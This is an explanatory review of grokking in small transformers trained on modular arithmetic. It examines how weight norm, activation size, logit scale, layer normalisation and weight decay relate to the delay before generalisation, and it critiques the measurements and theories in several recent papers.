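# Weight norm, activation size and layer normalisation in the timing of grokking

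## Grokking and the magnitudes that could affect its timing

Grokking is a pattern in neural-network training in which accuracy on unseen examples rises long after the network has fitted its training examples almost perfectly. For most of the run, the network appears only to have memorised the training examples, and it does little better than guessing on unseen ones. Then its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Researchers still disagree about what determines the length of the delay. Many of the proposed explanations refer to the size of something in the network, usually its weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. But several different sizes can be measured, they can move in different directions during the same run, and an experiment designed to control one often changes another. Most of the evidence comes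 from very small networks doing modular arithmetic, and much of the work from 2026 is in preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

### The task

The name comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in the tables of binary operations. Later researchers have mostly used addition modulo a prime $p$, where the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p=113$, the table has $p^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs. Experimenters train the network on a random share of these, commonly 30% (about 3,830 pairs), and test it on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4. Random guessing gives an accuracy just under 1%.

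The best-known accuracy curves in Power and colleagues' paper come from division modulo 97, with half the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The group deliberately chose an extreme case and ran it without the weight decay used in most of its other experiments.

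The training fraction strongly affects how long a network takes to generalise. For the composition of permutations of five objects (the group $S_5$), Power and colleagues found that, with around 25–30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plentiful data, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together, so generalisation is not delayed. On some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, networks never generalised within the training budget at any fraction up to 95%.

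### The standard network and what it learns

The network that many later studies copy or lightly modify is the one in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. It is a transformer with a single layer, and it reads three tokens: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. Leaving out the bias terms, its computation at the equals sign is

$$x^{(0)} = W_E t + \text{position}, \qquad x^{(1)} = x^{(0)} + \text{Attention}(x^{(0)}),$$
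$$x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x^{(1)}), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U x^{(2)}.$$

The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token $t$ into a vector of 128 numbers. Attention moves information from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign. The MLP then processes the combined vector using 512 simple units with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each part adds its output to a running vector $x$, called the residual stream. Finally, the unembedding $W_U$ produces one score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has no normalisation layers.

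A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The optimiser is AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients and separately applies weight decay, shrinking every weight by a fixed proportion. With learning rate $\eta = 0.001$ and decay strength $\lambda = 1$, each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda = 0.999$, so a weight that received no other update would halve about every 690 steps. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step. Their networks fitted the training data early and generalised after around 10,000 steps.

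Such a network eventually learns the Fourier solution, which represents numbers as angles on circles. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. Attention and the MLP combine them into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, using trigonometric identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. The final matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks when $c$ is the right sum. A single frequency gives a peak barely higher than its neighbours, but waves of several frequencies reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss markedly, whereas removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which is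 strong evidence that the network uses this method to compute its answers. They also found that the circuit formed between roughly steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the test loss was still flat. The sum of squared weights fell over the same period, which fits the proposal in *Omnigrok* (2022), by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, that weights must shrink before a network generalises.

### Weight norm, activation norm and output scale

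The total weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$. It is one number for the whole network and does not depend on the input. The same formula gives the norm of a single matrix, which need not change in step with the total norm. In the network just described, the two MLP matrices hold about 131,000 weights, more than half of the network's weights, and the unembedding holds only about 14,000. A large relative change in the unembedding may therefore hardly change the total norm, although the network uses that matrix to compute every logit.

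For a given input, the activation norm is the length of an internal vector, such as the residual stream at the equals sign. It depends on both the size of the weights and how well the vectors that the network adds together align. Output scale is the overall size of the logits, which determines how confident the predictions are.

The logit for answer $c$ shows how these fit together. Write $u_c$ for the row of the unembedding that belongs to $c$, $h$ for the final residual-stream vector, and $\phi_c$ for the angle between them. Then

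$$z_c = \tau\,\lVert u_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\phi_c,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant multiplier, equal to 1 in the standard network. So the logits can grow because the unembedding grows, because the activations grow, because the angles improve, or because an experimenter has changed $\tau$. (The literature has several names for $\tau$: readout scale, logit scale and, confusingly, temperature, which more often means its inverse.)

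Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated these quantities by training networks under all sixteen combinations of four switches: rescaling residual-stream vectors to length one, rescaling each row of the unembedding to length one, multiplying the logits by 10, and applying weight decay. When only the unembedding rows are rescaled, the logits still depend on $\lVert h\rVert$. Rescaling $h$ as well changes the output scale along with the geometry, so Hampton and colleagues decline to credit geometry alone for the effects they find.

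Other work distinguishes less sharply between these quantities. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixes the length of residual-stream vectors and explains the resulting speed-up by a law about the norm of the weights, while granting that the intervention does not constrain the full set of weights. The explanation may be right, but it depends on bounded activations leading to bounded weights, which the intervention does not establish.

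### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Most transformers outside this literature contain layers whose purpose is to control activation size. The two common ones act on a vector $x$ with $n$ entries:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are learned, with one value per entry. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the version that subtracts the mean. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) dropped the subtraction, on the hypothesis that the benefit comes from the rescaling.

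RMSNorm scales every vector to length $\sqrt{n}$, about 11.3 for a width of 128, and then applies a learned gain. The gain starts at 1, but training can change it, so ordinary normalisation still lets the network adjust the length of its normalised vectors, as Yildirim argues. Magnitude can also vary in the residual stream, because in a common arrangement the layer normalises only the copy that attention or the MLP reads and leaves the length of the stream itself unchanged.

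Normalisation also changes how the size of a weight matrix affects the output. If the layer acts directly on $Wx$, multiplying $W$ by any positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$). Such weights are called scale-invariant. The invariance holds only for rescaling the matrix as a whole, and Ba and colleagues show that rescaling the incoming weights of a single unit does change the output. They also note that normalising only the *input* to a matrix does not make that matrix scale-invariant. A matrix after the last normalisation layer, as the unembedding usually is, keeps its full effect on the scale of the output.

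### What happens when every weight doubles

A toy network shows how much hangs on this. Take three weight matrices and no biases:

$$f(x) = W_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)).$$

Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, doubling every weight doubles the first layer's output, quadruples the second layer's, and multiplies the logits by eight. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states that, in networks of this kind, scaling all the parameters by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^L$, where $L$ here is the number of matrices. Biases after the first layer break this rule, since a second-layer bias only doubles while the vector it is added to quadruples. One experiment in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) keeps only the first-layer biases so that the rule holds.

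The eightfold growth does not change any answer, because the highest logit is still the highest, but it does increase the model's confidence. Suppose three candidate answers have logits 2, 0 and 0 before the growth, which gives the first a probability of 79%. Afterwards the logits are 16, 0 and 0, and its probability is more than 99.9999%. If that answer is correct, the loss falls from 0.24 to about 0.0000002.

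With a normalisation layer before the last matrix, doubling $W_1$ and $W_2$ still quadruples the vector that reaches the layer, but the layer divides out the factor of four. Only the doubling of $W_3$ affects the logits, so they double, and the probability in the example rises to 96%. This assumes that the layer's gain stays the same; if it doubles too, the logits grow fourfold. The norm of the matrices has doubled in both networks, but the functions have changed by quite different amounts.

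Networks with the same architecture and the same weight norm can compute different functions. If each of the three matrices in the network without normalisation has norm 2, their squared norms add up to 12. Rescaling the matrices to norms $\sqrt{10}$, 1 and 1 leaves that sum unchanged but shrinks the logits to about 40% of their former size, because the output scales with the product of the three rescaling factors. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves this relation for ReLU networks of any depth. The same function can also have different weight norms. Multiplying $W_1$ by ten and dividing $W_2$ by ten, for example, changes the weight norm but not what the network computes. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes how to use this freedom to lower the weight norms of a trained network without changing its function.

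Doubling every weight has a more complicated effect in a real transformer than in the toy model. In the one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues, the direct route from embedding to unembedding passes through two matrices, so its contribution to the logits becomes four times as large. A route that also runs through attention and the MLP passes through six matrices, which taken alone would multiply its contribution by 64. The raw attention scores depend on four doubled factors, so they grow sixteenfold and attention becomes more sharply focused. The logits therefore do not scale by a single power of two, and even the network's answers may change.

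### Measuring the time to grok

Grokking time is the first training step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold. The delay is the number of steps between the network fitting its training set and grokking time. Many studies count epochs, or passes through the training set, instead of steps. An epoch is one step when every step uses the whole training set.

Researchers use different accuracy thresholds to date generalisation. Power and colleagues waited for 99%, and Hampton and colleagues for anything above 95%. Yildirim uses 95% for multiplication but describes the corresponding figures for addition as the time to reach 100%. These differences matter little where the accuracy curve is steep, but more where it flattens near the top. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), Singh, Misra and Orvieto instead date generalisation from when the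 test loss drops below 0.01. Loss depends on output scale, as the doubling example showed, so a network with larger logits can cross that threshold earlier than another that gives exactly the same answers. This is a drawback when the question is whether magnitude affects timing.

Experimenters also check test accuracy only at intervals. Hampton and colleagues checked every 200 epochs, and two of their fastest configurations averaged 660 and 820 epochs, a difference smaller than the interval between checks. The small modular-arithmetic experiment in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a much shorter interval of 20 updates.

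If a run has not generalised when its training budget ends, its grokking time is censored, meaning that we know only that it is longer than the budget. A report that a run did not grok therefore means only that it did not grok in the time allowed. Nanda and colleagues, whose main runs lasted 40,000 steps, report no grokking without weight decay or some other regulariser, yet the million-step division run of Power and colleagues eventually generalised without weight decay. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and batch sizes differ, but with a shorter budget the division run could also have been reported as not grokking.

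Leaving censored runs out of an average can reverse a comparison. Two of the sixteen configurations that Hampton and colleagues tested illustrate this. Both rescale the residual stream and the unembedding rows and use no weight decay, and they differ only in the logit multiplier:

| Logit multiplier | Runs that crossed 95% by epoch 50,000 | Mean over successful runs | Mean with the censored run counted as 50,000 |
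|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 911 | 5,820 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,240 | 1,240 |

The smaller multiplier is faster if only successful runs are counted, but nearly five times slower if the failure is included. The last column gives the restricted mean, which assigns every censored run the length of the budget. This measure also has a weakness, because one failed run in ten contributes most of the 5,820, and a budget of 100,000 epochs could have raised the figure past 10,000. With so few runs, it is sensible to report the number of successes next to any average. A median, which Power and colleagues used, is safe as long as fewer than half the runs fail.

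Yildirim's figures for $S_5$ need the same caution. Networks with LayerNorm took an average of 39,900 epochs to generalise and those with RMSNorm took 38,250, but each average leaves out two runs in ten that had not generalised by epoch 100,000. Counting each of those runs as 100,000 epochs raises the averages to roughly 51,900 and 50,600.

A network may not stay above the accuracy threshold after first crossing it. All 25 of the two-layer baseline networks that Hampton and colleagues trained to a fixed horizon passed 95%. Of these, 22 were at or below 95% again at one or more later checks, although 23 were above it at the end. Researchers who stop a run soon after it succeeds cannot detect such drops. Learning also continues after the crossing. Hampton and colleagues cite Truong's *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) for evidence that internal representations keep changing.

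Grokking times are hard to compare across papers. Yildirim's LayerNorm networks took an average of 54,160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 7,800 at 0.0006, a sevenfold difference with no change in architecture. The baseline of Hampton and colleagues closely resembles the network of Nanda and colleagues, with the same prime, width, training fraction and weight decay, but its learning rate is 0.0006 instead of 0.001. Only 2 of 10 baseline runs generalised within 50,000 epochs, whereas Nanda and colleagues consistently saw generalisation after about 10,000. It is unclear whether the learning rate explains the whole gap. The gap is larger than many of the effects that researchers have attributed to weight norm or normalisation, so a claimed speed-up means little unless the comparison runs come from the same study and use the same settings.

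## The theory that weights must shrink before a network generalises

*Omnigrok* traces the delay in generalisation to a mismatch between the curves of training loss and test loss against weight norm. To plot these curves, the researchers trained a network at each of many fixed norms, rescaling its weights to that norm after every step, and recorded both losses once the training loss had settled. Because training found a good direction for the weights at each norm, the curves show how the losses depend on the size of the weights alone.

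Plotted against weight norm, the training loss is L-shaped. At very small norms the network cannot fit its training examples, but beyond a certain norm the loss stays near zero however large the weights become. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm $w_c$. Above $w_c$, many solutions fit the training set but do badly on other data, and a network that starts with large weights soon reaches one of them. Its training loss is then so low that the gradients almost vanish, and without regularisation it would stay there. Weight decay, however, slowly reduces the norm towards $w_c$, where the test loss is low. On this account, the delay is the time this reduction takes. The paper describes the U shape as common in practice, not as provably universal.

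Networks show no delay on most tasks because standard initialisation usually gives a weight norm no larger than $w_c$. Modular arithmetic is different, according to the paper, because $w_c$ depends on how the network represents its inputs. If the embeddings of the numbers are random, the later layers must learn on the order of $p^2$ separate pairs, which takes large weights. If the embeddings are well organised, those layers have only about $p$ cases to learn and can do so with smaller weights. An initial norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for organised ones. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the norm rises while the network memorises, then drops below its initial value as the network generalises.

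### Producing and removing the delay

If large weights cause the delay, enlarging the initial weights should cause a delay in tasks that normally have none. *Omnigrok* first tested this on a small network learning to imitate another of the same design from 100 examples. When its initial weights were halved, the network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. When they were doubled, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. Weight decay did not affect how long the network took to fit the training set.

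Larger initial weights also delayed generalisation on three standard datasets. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. Test accuracy then improved long after the network had fitted the training images. On 1,000 film reviews from IMDb, a recurrent network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted its training data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only at around step 1,000. On QM9, a database of small molecules, tripling the initial weights delayed the drop in test loss until about step 10,000.

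These delays occurred only when training sets were small and weights were large. With plenty of data, the test loss stays low over a wider range of norms, and a large initial norm does less harm. The molecule runs fit the theory less well because they used no weight decay. The paper infers that training must supply some implicit regularisation, but does not identify the source.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained the transformer on modular addition, starting it at 0.8 times its standard initial norm and holding the norm there throughout. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This shows that the network can learn the task without first going through a high-norm phase. The experiment does not isolate weight norm as the cause, because capping all the weights also limits the size of the activations and logits.

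### How long weight decay takes

Suppose that the gradients vanish once the network has fitted its training data, so that only weight decay changes the weights. Each step then multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, and after $t$ steps

$$\lVert\theta_t\rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\lVert\theta_0\rVert \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,\lVert\theta_0\rVert,$$

so shrinking the norm by a factor $r$ takes

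$$t \approx \frac{\ln r}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, where the norm halves about every 693 steps, a tenfold fall takes about 2,300. The *squared* norm shrinks at twice the rate, losing a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step.

According to this formula, halving either the decay or the learning rate should double the delay. The starting norm matters much less, because doubling it adds only one halving time. *Omnigrok* found that the transformer's time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength $\lambda$ across roughly two orders of magnitude, although some random seeds consistently took longer than others. On MNIST, with initial weights nine times the usual size, the relation held for decay strengths between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

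Inverse proportionality is good evidence that weight decay drives the change, but it does not show that the weights simply shrink. Nanda and colleagues' network takes roughly 10,000 steps to generalise. Over that many steps, decay alone would reduce its weight norm by a factor of about 22,000. The actual fall is far smaller, so the gradients must be counteracting most of the decay.

A toy model in *Omnigrok* allows for this. Its path has two stages, a free fall in norm while the training loss is negligible and then a slower drift along the boundary where the training loss starts to rise. During the drift, decay pushes the network towards smaller weights, the gradient prevents it from losing its fit, and the representation gradually improves. The total time is

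$$t = \frac{L + h\tan\alpha}{\eta\lambda},$$

where $L$ is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, $h$ is how far the representation has to change, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. More training data makes the angle smaller, and so shortens the delay. The time is still inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, but it is longer than the fall in norm alone would require.

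### The norm-separation delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the delay based on the fall in squared norm, $V=\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. If $V_{\text{mem}}$ is its value when the network has memorised the training set and $V_{\text{post}}$ its value after generalisation, the law is

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right).$$

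The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides agree up to constant factors. The effective contraction rate $\gamma$ is the fraction of the squared norm that the network loses per step. A further term accounts for the delay before test accuracy reflects the change. The group expects this delay to be short.

The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, that the gradient of the training loss is therefore zero, and that the outputs are approximately linear in the weights near such a fit. It also assumes little noise in the updates. Each step then multiplies $V$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, which lies between $1-2\eta\lambda$ and $1-\eta\lambda$. The squared norm therefore takes at least

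$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

steps to fall to $V_{\text{post}}$, and at most about twice that. The lower figure is just the pure-decay time from the previous section, written in terms of the squared norm.

This argument is sound under its assumptions, but it covers only how long the norm takes to fall. The step from a small norm to generalisation is weaker. An appendix splits the weights into a part that carries the Fourier solution and stays the same, and a remainder that disappears as the norm falls. But if the gradient really is zero, decay shrinks both parts by the same factor. In a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, this only scales down the logits and leaves every answer unchanged. The useful part can stay the same while the rest decays only if the gradient preserves it.

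The proof also does not establish that memorising takes a larger norm than generalising. It shows only that the ratio of the two squared norms exceeds some positive constant, which need not be greater than one. The evidence for a gap comes from measurements on modular addition, where $V_{\text{mem}}$ was between 7.5 and 28.5 times $V_{\text{post}}$ across seven primes.

The contraction rate $\gamma$ is also empirical. The theory describes stochastic gradient descent, the simpler optimiser that AdamW modifies, but at the group's standard settings that optimiser failed to fit the training set in all five runs. The group therefore tested the law with AdamW and fitted $\gamma$ to the recorded norms. Truong and colleagues present the law as a complement to the circuit-efficiency account, which explains why the general solution eventually replaces memorisation but not how long this takes.

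### Checking the formula against training runs

The group trained 293 networks, most of them one-layer transformers learning modular addition from half the table. In ten runs with $p=97$, $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, the squared norm after memorisation closely followed an exponential decline towards a floor, at a rate of about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of $2\eta\lambda=0.002$, a figure that also appears in the paper's appendix. The measured decline is about 30% slower, so here too the gradients slow the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues wrongly compare the measured rate with $\eta\lambda=0.001$, the rate for the unsquared norm, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 41%.

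The runs at different primes allow a direct check. The two prediction columns below are calculated from the published norms, the first with the pure-decay rate of 0.002 and the second with the average fitted rate of 0.00145.

| Prime $p$ | $V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}}$ | Measured delay (steps) | Predicted by pure decay | Predicted with fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 28.5 | 2,086 | 1,676 | 2,311 |
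| 89 | 16.8 | 1,328 | 1,411 | 1,946 |
| 97 | 14.0 | 950 | 1,319 | 1,820 |
| 127 | 7.5 | 585 | 1,007 | 1,389 |

Truong and colleagues say their predictions use the fitted rate, but the numbers they print match the pure-decay column to within half a percent. Larger norm ratios go with longer delays, and the correlation between predicted and measured delays is 0.91 across 49 runs. However, the formula understates how much the delay varies between primes. From the smallest prime to the largest, the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by only 1.7. The fitted rate overestimates the delay at every prime, probably because the norm keeps falling after test accuracy passes the threshold, which makes $V_{\text{post}}$ too low an endpoint.

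Changes in weight decay fit the law better. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average grokking time from 12,700 steps to 2,100. Under pure decay at this learning rate, the delay multiplied by $\lambda$ and divided by $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$ should always be 500. The measured averages ranged from 434 to 625. No network with $\lambda=0.01$ or less generalised within 15,000 steps. The group attributes these failures to the lack of a norm gap, but the runs may just have been too short. At $\lambda=0.01$, pure decay would take about 100,000 steps to bring the squared norm down to the level that the networks with $\lambda=0.1$ reached.

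With stronger decay ($\lambda=2$), three of ten networks generalised, after an average of more than 43,000 steps, although the mean squared norm was almost the same at memorisation (599) as afterwards (602). A theorem in the paper rules out any delay between memorisation and generalisation without a fall in norm, so these runs look like counterexamples unless the networks also took a very long time to fit their training data.

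The law predicts the delay much less accurately when the learning rate changes. Cutting $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average grokking time from 1,760 steps to 100,350, a factor of 57, although the law predicts a delay only about ten times as long. One of the five runs at the lower rate did not generalise. The law also underestimates the effect of changing the task. For $p=97$, the delay for modular multiplication was 3.5 times as long as for addition, which Truong and colleagues attribute to multiplication's larger norm ratio. But the logarithm of that ratio was only 21% larger, and the norm contracted slightly faster, so the formula predicts an increase of about 13%.

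For sparse parity, where the network must report whether the sum of a few selected bits is odd, the weight norm rose during training and the network generalised without delay. The group counts this as a successful prediction, but its follow-up paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), notes that these networks never entered the phase of shrinking norms to which the theorem applies. The paper leaves a theorem covering both cases to future work.

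Yildirim's LayerNorm networks, which averaged 54,160 steps at $\eta=0.0001$, provide an independent test. If weight decay of $\lambda=1$ had acted alone throughout, the norm would have fallen by a factor of $e^{5.416}$, or about 225. In the addition runs of Truong and colleagues, the norm itself (not its square) fell by a factor of only 2.7 to 5.3. A 225-fold fall is implausible, so gradients must have opposed the decay in Yildirim's networks too.

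Using a measured rate does not solve the problem. If the squared norm fell 14-fold, as in the addition runs with $p=97$, and contracted at the group's fitted rate of $1.41\eta\lambda$, the delay would be about 18,700 steps, roughly a third of the observed delay. Matching the observed delay would require a rate of about $0.49\eta\lambda$, a quarter of the pure-decay rate. Using the average rate over the whole plateau in Yildirim's own runs would give the right delay automatically, because the formula would divide the total fall in $\ln V$ by the average fall per step. To predict the delay, one would have to measure the rate early and estimate the endpoint in advance.

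Truong and colleagues tried to predict the delay by fitting the decline in norm over the first 50 to 100 steps after memorisation and using the fitted floor as $V_{\text{post}}$. Over 60 runs at one setting, the predictions were off by about 35% on average and were nearly always too high. The delay varied by only about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average delay would have been more accurate. The method could still be useful for comparing settings if it were calibrated across them.

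### Minimising the norm without losing the fit

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that, once a network has fitted its training data, learning follows gradient descent on the weight norm, restricted to weights that give zero training loss. Weight decay pushes the weights towards zero, and the gradient of the training loss cancels the part of that push that would worsen the fit. The remaining part moves the network to another perfect fit with a smaller norm.

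The paper illustrates this with a linear model that learns to add three numbers and whose output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. The weights that fit the training data form a plane. From four different starting points, the model first reached the plane and then moved straight to the point on it with the smallest norm, close to the correct solution $(1,1,1)$. The plane whose nearest point to the origin is $(1,1,1)$ has the equation $w_1+w_2+w_3=3$, and the training data produce this plane if the three numbers in every example are equal.

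A worked case shows why the delay can be long even when the norm changes little. Suppose the model has reached the plane at $(3,1,-1)$. This fits the training data but gives wrong answers when the three numbers differ. Its weights are the sum of the correct solution $(1,1,1)$ and an error $(2,0,-2)$. Decay shrinks both, but the gradient restores the correct part, because losing it would raise the training loss. Nothing restores the error, which shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The squared norm is therefore

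$$V_t \approx 3 + 8\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t},$$

an exponential decline to a floor, which is the same form that Truong and colleagues fitted to their transformers. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, reducing the error 100-fold takes about 4,600 steps. Over that time the norm falls only from 3.3 to 1.7, which pure decay would achieve in about 650 steps. The delay depends on how far the error has to shrink, and the total norm is a poor guide to that because most of what remains is the part worth keeping.

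In a network like this, a delay of 54,160 steps at $\eta=0.0001$ would mean that the error had shrunk 225-fold, which can happen with only a modest fall in total norm. The example shows that a long delay can accompany a small change in norm, but real transformers are not linear, and nobody has shown that this happens in Yildirim's runs.

The same example shows that shrinking is not enough for generalisation. If the true rule were $2x_1+x_2$, training examples with three equal numbers would not change, and the model would still move to $(1,1,1)$, which would now be wrong. The norm would fall, but any improvement on new examples would come only from chance resemblance between the two rules. The theory therefore holds only if the task and the architecture make the general solution the one with the smallest norm.

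Lyu, Jin and colleagues have proved a related result for homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a positive constant scales the output by a fixed power of that constant. The three-matrix network without biases is one example. As Truong and colleagues summarise the result, such networks go through a sharp transition if they start with large weights and train with weak decay. They first behave like a linear model with fixed features, then learn new features and favour solutions with a large margin, meaning a large gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, relative to the size of the weights. Maximising the margin for a given norm is equivalent to minimising the norm for a given margin, so this is another form of norm minimisation. The proof gives the theory a firmer basis than the delay law does, but it does not cover the standard transformer, which is not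 homogeneous.

### Norms measured when networks generalise

If a critical norm triggers generalisation, different networks should have similar norms when they grok. Manir and Rupa checked this in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), using the root-mean-square weight, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. In all six of their configurations, it fell rapidly to a low plateau, and the network grokked near the bottom of the fall. Across the five models of width 512, the value at grokking was $0.0219\pm0.0032$, a spread of 14.5%. Networks using ReLU and the smoother GELU activation function grokked at the same norm, although one had a delay 6.9 times as long as the other. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm reaches the threshold but doesn't change the threshold itself.

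Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that each configuration had only one seed. The plateau also allows a simpler reading, because once the norm has levelled off, networks that generalise at quite different times will have nearly the same norm when they do so, whether or not that norm triggers generalisation. In the three-weight example, the norm is almost constant for most of the time the error takes to disappear.

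*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compares norms within each run. In all 14 of its runs with a delay, the norm fell steadily after memorisation, and the paper conjectures that generalisation comes when the norm reaches between 0.3 and 0.5 of its value at memorisation. The norm at memorisation did not predict grokking time (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. These results would be expected if the delay depends on a relative fall in norm, but also if a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay speeds up both the fall and the learning, without either causing the other.

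Separating these possibilities requires an intervention. In a norm-freezing test, the group behind the delay law either froze the norm or switched off weight decay once the network had memorised the training data. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. Switching off decay also removes the force that moves the network between perfect fits, so only the frozen runs are evidence about the norm itself. Even those runs might have grokked with a larger training budget, since networks held at a high norm did eventually generalise in the clamp experiments in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*.

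## Evidence that the weight norm is a by-product

Weights may shrink because the network has found a better solution, rather than the other way round. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for this. It uses "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. It supposes that two kinds of circuit can fit the training data: one that memorises the examples, and one that computes answers by a general method such as the Fourier solution. Training finds the memorising circuit quickly and the general one slowly, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits from a smaller weight norm.

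After a network has fitted its training data, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss, while weight decay penalises larger weights. A network that contains both a general circuit and a memorising circuit can therefore lower its total loss by strengthening the general one and weakening the memorising one. This switch raises test accuracy and lowers the weight norm.

A simplified version of the model that Varma and colleagues simulated makes this concrete. Suppose the general circuit contributes $w_G$ to the correct logit on every training example and the memorising circuit contributes $w_M$, with $w_G+w_M=1$. Suppose too that the circuits use separate weights, with norms $w_G$ and $2w_M$. The squared norm of the whole network is then

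$$V = w_G^2+4w_M^2.$$

With memorisation alone, $V$ is 4. As the general circuit takes over, $V$ falls to its minimum of 0.8 at $w_G=0.8$. On an unseen example, the correct answer scores $w_G$ and some wrong answer scores $w_M$, so the network starts to answer correctly when $w_G$ passes 0.5, where $V$ is 1.25. Many such runs would show the same "critical" norm every time, although the value just reflects how much norm one circuit needs relative to the other. Without the general circuit, weight decay could bring $V$ below 4 only by shrinking the training logits.

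In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the general circuit began to grow substantially around step 2,500 and displaced the memorising one, while the total norm fell. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the network never generalised. When both circuits learned equally fast, there was no delay. The circuits were hard-coded lookup tables, so the simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks contain them.

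### Testing circuit efficiency

The theory predicts a critical dataset size at which general and memorising circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay should favour memorisation below that size and generalisation above it. This is because a general circuit already gives the right answer for an added example, so it needs no extra weight norm, while a memorising circuit needs more weight norm to store the example.

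Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure the weight norm that memorising and general networks need to reach a given logit. They produced purely memorising networks by giving the training pairs random labels. They produced purely general ones by using large training sets, and checked that the Fourier components supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm when the training set was larger, and general networks did not. The norm needed varied a great deal between random seeds, though, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less than the general ones.

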